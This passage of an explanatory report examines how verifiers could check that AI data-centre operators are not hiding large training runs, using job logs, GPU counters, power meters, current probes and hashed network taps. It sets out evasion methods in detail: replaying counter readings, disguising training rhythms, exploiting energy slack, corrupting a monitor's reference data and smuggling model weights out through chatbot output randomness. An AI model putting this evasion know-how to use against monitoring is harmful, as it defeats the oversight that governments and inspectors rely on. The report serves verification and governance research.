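An operator could exploit this by declaring a run with recomputation, running it without, and using the saved compute for something else. The Commission's method doesn't help, because it doesn't require companies to count recomputation. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a declaration that satisfied the Commission would leave a third of the chips' operations unexplained.

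Baker and colleagues would cap the number of operations a chip may perform for each operation the model needs. The strictest cap allows no recomputation. That has no effect when a model is answering users, because answering normally involves no recomputation, but it would make training considerably less efficient.

They also describe a subtler trick. Suppose the readings from one server fit either 100 units of training or 200 units of inference, and those from another fit either 200 units of training or 100 of inference. An operator that ran 200 units of inference on the first and 200 of training on the second could hide half its work by declaring 100 units of training on the first and 100 of inference on the second. The verifier can reject that declaration because swapping the two declared jobs would have produced twice as much of both, and an honest operator is unlikely to have missed that.

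The remaining method checks whether each chip's power use and data traffic match the pattern expected of the declared work, but an operator might find a way to reproduce that pattern in fewer chip-hours.

### Number formats and failed runs

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Since an H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, a GPU-hour can include twice as many countable training operations. This concern is realistic, since each GPU averaged about 8.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in SAKURAONE's 512-GPU benchmark. At that speed, a 10²⁶ run on the 100,000-GPU cluster would need 34 million GPU-hours, and the margin would shrink from 8% to about 4%. For a 10²⁵ run, it would be 0.4%.

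The verifier can look up which format a declared job used. It has no such information about a hidden run, so it has to assume the run used the fastest format in which training works.

Crashes create a gap in the other direction, because GPUs do work that doesn't end up in any finished model. A job on 10,000 GPUs that saves its progress every hour and crashes twice a day would lose an average of half an hour of work per crash. That is 10,000 of its 240,000 GPU-hours each day, or about 4%. The job log would record those hours as allocated, and GPU readings would show the GPUs as busy, but a calculation from the model's size and training data would leave those hours out.

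If the whole 100,000-GPU cluster lost time at that rate, it would lose over 36 million GPU-hours in a year, enough for five runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Exit codes and checkpoint timestamps can support the operator's account of a crash, but they are weaker evidence than a finished run because the lost work left no final result for the verifier to compare with a re-run.

### Runs split over clusters and months

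Unexplained GPU-hours that are harmless at one operator can add up to enough for a large run across several. If ten operators under one government each have 100,000 GPUs and each leaves 0.8% of its GPU-hours for the year unexplained, none of them has nearly enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but together they have 70 million GPU-hours, which is just enough.

Splitting a run over time works the same way. The large cluster has 72 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If a tenth of that is unexplained every month, the unexplained hours are too few for a 10²⁶ run in any single month but enough over ten months. An operator can save a partly trained model and continue later, so the verifier has to carry unexplained hours forward instead of starting from zero at each inspection.

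Training across distant clusters is less efficient because the GPUs have to exchange updates over slow connections. Scher and Thiergart don't think a verifier can rely on this inefficiency. They expect progress in distributed training to make it possible to combine sites with around 5,000 chips each, and a government that wanted to break an agreement would have good reason to try.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adds that a developer could train several networks separately, each below the limit, and later combine them as parts of one system. There would be little traffic between the runs to notice. The paper says that smaller parts would probably make a weaker system, and suggests setting limits somewhat lower to allow for such combinations. But a lower limit also leaves less room for error in the accounts. Cutting a 10²⁶ limit by a factor of ten would reduce the margin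 on the 100,000-GPU cluster from 8% to 0.8%.

Scher and Thiergart's most practical answer is to limit the wiring. A cluster could be split into pods of, say, 128 GPUs, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The slow connections could carry text for users but not the updates that GPUs exchange in training. Inspectors could check the wiring with site visits and cameras, without seeing any code.

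At the speed assumed above, a pod of 128 GPUs could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take it about six years. The verifier wouldn't need to know what each pod had been doing, and recomputation and crashes would no longer matter. But the limits might hinder legitimate work with images or video, and better methods of distributed training might make the limits ineffective. A pod could still generate text for a training run somewhere else.

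### When the error is larger than the run

The sum can rule out a run only if the unexplained hours, plus the possible error in the explained ones, come to less than the run would need. Suppose the operator of the 100,000-GPU cluster explains 95% of the year. The remaining 5% is 44 million GPU-hours, less than the 69 million needed for a 10²⁶ run. But if the verifier's estimate of the explained hours could be 5% too high, another 42 million may be unaccounted for, and the two together are enough for the run. If the estimate could be only 2% too high, the total is about 60 million, which is too few for a run at the slower 16-bit speed but does not rule out a faster one.

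Adding up the hours in job records involves hardly any error of this kind, because Slurm records starts and ends to the second. The error comes from the verifier's estimate of how much work was done during those hours. A 30% margin is adequate for the Commission's purpose of deciding whether a known model is above or below a threshold. The same margin on everything the 100,000-GPU cluster did in a year would be 263 million GPU-hours, enough for nearly four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

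The method works best on clusters that are small compared with the forbidden run, and on larger ones where a few well-documented jobs fill almost all the time. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of computing workloads as an unsolved problem, and it gets harder as clusters grow. On a cluster of a million such GPUs, a 10²⁶-operation run would use only 0.8% of the year's capacity, or about three days of the whole cluster's time.

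## Checking the log against measurements the operator does not control

The job records do not account for all GPU time, and the operator can only describe the rest as idle or under repair. To test that description, a verifier needs a second record of what the GPUs did. How strong that record is as evidence depends on who could falsify it.

| Second record | Who controls it | What it adds to a job log |
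|---|---|---|
| Counters built into each GPU | The operator, whose software reads them | How hard each GPU worked, including when it had no job |
| Power meter on the feed to a building or rack | The verifier owns the meter, but the operator controls everything behind it | Signs of a large training run, and the total energy used |
| Current probe on one GPU's supply cable | The verifier, unless someone tampers with the probe | Whether that GPU's activity resembled the declared work |
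| Tap on the network links | The verifier, while the operator checks what the tap sends out | A fixed record of the data that went in and out, for testing individual log entries |

### Counters inside the GPU

Nvidia GPUs take measurements of their own activity, such as power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Software can read these measurements once a second without noticeably slowing the GPU. They contain no code, data or model, so sharing them reveals much less than sharing launch scripts.

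Matching these measurements to a job log by time would show GPUs that were busy when the log listed no job for them. It might also expose the chatbot job that trained a model at night, if the verifier could tell training from serving. Training adds a backward pass, so it takes roughly three times as much energy as serving to process the same text.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a classifier that uses nine of these counters to distinguish training from other workloads. The team trained and tested it on 1,404 labelled runs across nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. It classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly.

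It also labelled 3.1% of the windows without training as training. At that rate, the chatbot job's 184,320 GPU-hours would produce about 680,000 false flags in a month. Nobody could investigate every flag, so a verifier would have to look for cases where many GPUs stayed flagged together for hours.

The team then spent five rounds disguising training as other work and retraining the classifier on the disguises. Its accuracy averaged 92% on disguises it had not seen, but fell to 43% in the hardest case, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training was easier to detect across several GPUs than on one, which is encouraging because large runs need many GPUs.

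All of this assumes that the operator's software reports genuine readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the software could replay old readings from a permitted job while a hidden job runs. Improving the classifier would not help. The counter study lists three protections its method would need against a dishonest owner, all requiring hardware support: a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signatures that prevent replay, and a secure start-up for the monitoring program.

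Counters are much better evidence against a cloud customer, provided that the cloud company controls the host system and reads them itself.

### The rhythm of training at a power meter

A verifier can own a power meter, seal it and read it without using the operator's software. From outside the building, a large training run is easiest to recognise by the rhythm of its power draw, which rises and falls about once a second as thousands of GPUs compute together and then exchange results. A serving cluster normally has no steady rhythm, because it handles many requests that start and finish at different moments.

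Kimpson and colleagues look for this rhythm in five minutes of meter readings at a time:

1. They divide the readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. For each piece, they calculate how strongly the power swings at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. They search for a path through the pieces that stays on strong swings while changing frequency only slowly. The rhythm of a real run drifts, because every training step waits for the slowest GPU.
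4. If the best path is stronger than 99% of those found in simulated buildings without a large run, they count it as training.

In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%.

An operator can disturb the rhythm to hide a run from the meter, but of the eight kinds of disguise the team applied to a run's schedule, only one hid a large share of the five-minute windows. Even with its strongest version, 87% of runs did not stay hidden for a whole day. In experiments, training a small language model equally well with that version also took 93% more computing. If the same were true of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, its share of the 100,000-GPU cluster's yearly capacity would rise from 8% to about 15%, which would make it harder to hide in the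 accounts.

The method suits a building that declares only serving. The hypothetical 1,000-GPU cluster also declares training jobs, which have their own rhythms, so the verifier would have to match each rhythm to a job in the log. The team detected every run it tested, but the smallest made up a fifth of the building's AI load, and a run on the 100 idle GPUs would make up only about a tenth.

Some honest work could cause false alarms. For example, a batch of evaluation questions can repeat with much the same rhythm as training. An operator could also install enough energy storage to smooth the load before it reaches the meter, perhaps to help the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a second meter between the storage and the GPUs.

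### Why energy use is a weak limit on computation

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier might hope to check the job log's totals against an electricity meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a check would leave room for, using measurements from Nvidia A100 GPUs. Their starting point is a sum:

total energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + background energy

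The meter measures only total energy use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On an A100, a 32-bit operation on the values that used the most energy took 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an 8-bit operation on zeros took 0.8. The same meter reading could therefore come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

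Suppose the operator declares a job in 16-bit numbers, and the verifier has confirmed that the job ran in that format. Let h be the share of the GPU's 16-bit capacity that the job uses. The limit on hidden work follows in five steps:

1. A declared operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. An honest job might use 2.19, so the verifier has to accept that much. If the job really uses 1.10, it leaves 1.09 picojoules per operation for something else.

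2. A hidden 8-bit operation can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules. The energy left over from each declared operation pays for about 2.14 hidden ones.

3. The GPU's background power could lie anywhere in a range 41 watts wide. That uncertainty pays for further hidden operations equal to 26% of capacity, which brings the energy limit to 2.14h + 0.26.

4. Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared job leaves a share of 1 − h free, and an A100 runs 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit speed, so the time limit is 2(1 − h).

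5. Hidden work has to fit within both limits. The energy limit rises with h and the time limit falls, and they meet at h = 0.42, where both are 1.16.

A job that used 42% of the GPU's capacity could therefore leave room for hidden operations equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations and the hidden operations run faster.

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the declared and hidden work both use as little energy as possible and that background power is at its lowest, but nobody has shown that one schedule can achieve all three. The team therefore also ran pairs of real jobs that used equal energy, one accurately declared and one with extra operations hidden in it. In the most successful pair, the hidden operations equaled 41% of capacity. The true worst case for an A100 is between 41% and 116%. If the hidden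 work had to use 16-bit numbers, as the team expects of frontier training, the upper limit would be 66%.

More information about the declared and hidden work brings the limit down. Each row here keeps the conditions above it:

| Condition | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs that work to measure its energy use, knowing the GPU's clock speed and where its data was held | 0.34 |
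| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| Background power is that of a GPU already in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The result in the second row is the hardest to achieve in practice. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method ready for use today that would let a verifier reliably establish the clock speed of an operator's GPU. Without knowing the clock speed, a verifier who re-runs the declared work can lower the limit only to about 1. The 0.34 figure also depends on the verifier's GPUs using nearly the same energy per operation as the operator's.

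An electricity meter alone can't make up for missing job records. If 0.059 applied to every GPU in the 100,000-GPU example, hidden work over a year could reach about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for nearly two runs of 10²⁶.

### A probe on one GPU's supply

A probe clamped around a GPU's power cable picks up much finer detail than a building's meter. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled one Nvidia H200's current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle GPU. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

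The clearest sign of training was a brief, recognisable drop in current when the program updated the model, which happens because memory speed limits that step. The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as serving, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. A classifier trained on some of the disguises detected most of the others almost every time. One was considerably harder to detect until the researchers added a rule aimed at the update step.

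A classifier like this needs examples of training, and an operator may disguise training in a way that nobody has recorded. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests the opposite approach, in which a program learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. The program scored each five-second window by how much it differed from recordings of that work, and raised an alarm when three windows out of five differed too much.

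The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training, under five kinds of disguise. On a separate day of recordings, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared serving. These episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and half of the program's alarms came within three seconds of the start of training.

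The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The false-alarm rate for serving is therefore very uncertain and could be as high as six an hour. At one false alarm per 8.35 idle hours, the invented cluster's 72,000 idle GPU-hours a month would produce about 8,600 false alarms. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but a monitor that worked well on one GPU could still raise more alarms on a thousand GPUs than inspectors could handle.

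An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. A technician's test of a repaired GPU would probably set it off, and an entry for that test in the job log would explain the alarm. The program also accepts all three kinds of declared work at any time, so if a GPU served an undeclared chatbot during hours that the log lists as idle, the verifier would have to notice that serving didn't match the log.

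The approach depends on the reference, the set of recordings that defines normal work. Mistakes in it can be obvious, as when the study left out all idle time and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. A corrupted reference is worse because the monitor can raise no alarm at all. If the operator trains a model while the verifier is making the recordings, the program may learn to treat training as normal, or the alarm threshold may be set too high. In one test, training made up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, and the monitor then missed an entire hidden run and raised no alarms on declared work.

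Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording of the reference and spread it over several days. With a short reference made from one day's serving, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of serving on other days. Inspectors should also test the monitor periodically by running known training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible. In the test with the corrupted threshold, ordinary training still set off the monitor, so a check with ordinary training would have missed the corruption.

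### How much ran, and whether it looked right

The studies measured the electricity supply to answer different questions, so their results may seem to conflict. Power readings can fail to rule out hidden work larger than a GPU's declared capacity, yet a probe measuring electrical current found nearly all the hidden training on an H200.

The limit of 1.16 concerns how many operations ran. It depends only on the total energy used over a period, not on how the power changed from moment to moment. The supply-current study tests whether the current fluctuated as it does during declared work. Its method excludes the size of the current by design, and its probe doesn't register a steady current, so it couldn't measure total energy.

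Two jobs can use the same energy but draw current in very different patterns. The energy-matched jobs on the A100 might well have been distinguishable with a current probe, although nobody has tested this. But an operator could also declare one chatbot and secretly serve a second, similar one on the same GPU. The current might look normal throughout, and the verifier would have only a weak limit on how much extra work the GPU had done.

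The current probe is the better way to check whether a job log entry has the right label and whether a GPU listed as idle was really idle. Neither method gives a good estimate of total computation.

### Network taps and random checks

Power and current measurements can show that an undeclared workload ran, but not which model or data it used. Network traffic contains that information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would keep a copy of the traffic, and the verifier could use the hashes to detect any later changes to it.

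The verifier then picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The number of checks needed for that confidence depends on the fraction of records that are false, not on the amount of traffic. If only one record in a million were false, the verifier would need about 3.2 million checks.

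The operator fears that a device like this will leak secrets to the verifier, and the verifier fears that the operator will control it. The design therefore uses passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre without electronics, so that each side can watch the other's equipment and recompute its results. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two.

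Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a complete inspection system built around such taps. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In this system, the operator also writes a manifest, a list of claims about what the machines were doing and which hashes belong to each task. For example, the operator might claim that the traffic between two given times contains a chatbot's reply to a certain request.

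A job log could supply the outline of a manifest. The verifier treats both as claims to test:

1. The verifier chooses some hashes, and the operator supplies the original data and the manifest entries for them.

2. At least three isolated computer systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check that the data match the hashes and the manifest. They stand in the operator's own building, so confidential data never leave it.

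3. Each system has the work re-run on fast AI hardware. That hardware receives the inputs but not the expected answer, so it can't fake a match.

4. The systems compare their conclusions, and only an agreed result goes to the verifier.

If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the parties have to investigate, because a technical fault could also be the cause.

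In the "chat-serving" example, overnight fine-tuning might send nothing past the tap, which would then have no trace of it. But if the operator then answered users with the new model and kept the old model's name in the manifest, re-running a sample of replies would give different answers.

The taps are meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving the building, but they don't directly stop the work. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data an operator could still smuggle out in the randomness of ordinary chatbot replies. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could send out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making AI programs give exactly the same answer to the same input would prevent most of this smuggling, and some developers have made progress on this.

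When GPUs are serving models, the tapped area can be as small as a few hundred of them. Monitoring a training run requires tapping either the perimeter of the whole training cluster or its internal network, where traffic is far heavier and taps cost more.

### How far the tests go

| Method | Largest test so far | What nobody has tested yet |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using GPU counters | Servers with up to eight GPUs | A whole cluster whose owner can't alter the readings |
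| Rhythm at a building's power meter | Simulated data | A real data centre |
| Limit on hidden work from energy use | Single A100s, using the chip's own energy counter | An external meter, or several GPUs together |
| Classifier using supply current | One H200 | Other GPUs |
| Comparing supply current with declared work | One H200 running a small language model | Several GPUs, large models, or an operator who adapts to the monitor |
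| Network taps with hashed traffic | A software simulation of part of the device, at 39 megabits a second | Working hardware on a data centre's links, which typically carry 100 gigabits a second |

The records that are hardest for the operator to falsify have had the least testing. Only the counter-based classifier has worked on more than one real GPU, and it relies on the record that is easiest to falsify.

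Some of these methods could work better with more GPUs. The rhythm in power draw comes from GPUs working in step, so it should be much stronger in a building's power supply than on a single card. But energy limits could become harder to use, because the operator can choose how to spread declared work over the machines, and Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their limit to a whole data centre.

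### Willing clusters or hostile states

Researchers disagree about where to start. One proposal is for publicly funded computing centres to publish GPU counter readings now, labelled by the kind of job that produced them. Anyone could then use the archive to develop detection methods or try to defeat them. Power meters, current probes and network taps could be added to the same clusters later.

The main argument for this is the research's lack of realistic data. Leading AI companies have large clusters but probably won't publish labelled readings, while independent researchers can label their jobs but have only a few GPUs. Public projects have both the scale and the freedom to publish. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, for example, has more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, and its users have trained an open model, Apertus, on it.

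Supporters also point to Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, which failed for about a week in July 2019 while officials said very little. Within about two months, volunteers had built a network of receivers that let anyone monitor the satellites. But Galileo broadcasts its signals to everybody, and nobody was trying to deceive the volunteers. A data centre's operator has to choose to release its readings, and the operators that do so are likely to be the ones nobody is worried about. Voluntary disclosure could also help a company look cooperative while avoiding real inspection.

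Cankaya starts from the opposite assumption. In the MIRI design, the operator is a government working with all its country's companies, and the verifier is a rival government that may be trying to steal secrets. Any reading from the operator's own chips could therefore be false. Cankaya also advises against waiting for a chip both governments trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope, and decades of work on nuclear inspections have produced only very simple electronics that both sides would accept.

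This operator is vulnerable because it wants to keep its cheating secret. It has to deceive every layer of monitoring every time, since a single detection would expose it. The operator has reason to comply if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss it would suffer, is greater than what it expects to gain from cheating. Random checks of a small part of the record can be enough to meet that condition.

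The drawback is that such a system needs guards, inspections, sealed links and hardware that nobody has yet built and tested together. Cankaya wants to use existing parts, deploy them within weeks or months, and keep the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally below 1%. No installation has shown that the design can meet these requirements.

The two camps are planning for different operators. Open telemetry relies on an operator that wants to help. It could quickly produce good research data, but it would prove nothing about a government that falsifies its readings. The MIRI design could still work against such a government, but it would be excessive for a university that wants to check its own job log.

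Data from willing clusters would also help with the harder case, if they collect the right kind. Kimpson and colleagues had to invent their own model of how a serving cluster draws power, but a real verifier would need measured readings to set its alarm threshold. Counter readings taken once a second, as in the classifier study, would be too slow, because training itself cycles about once a second. If a public cluster also put a faster meter on its power feed and published the readings with its job log, researchers could test the method on a real building for the first time.
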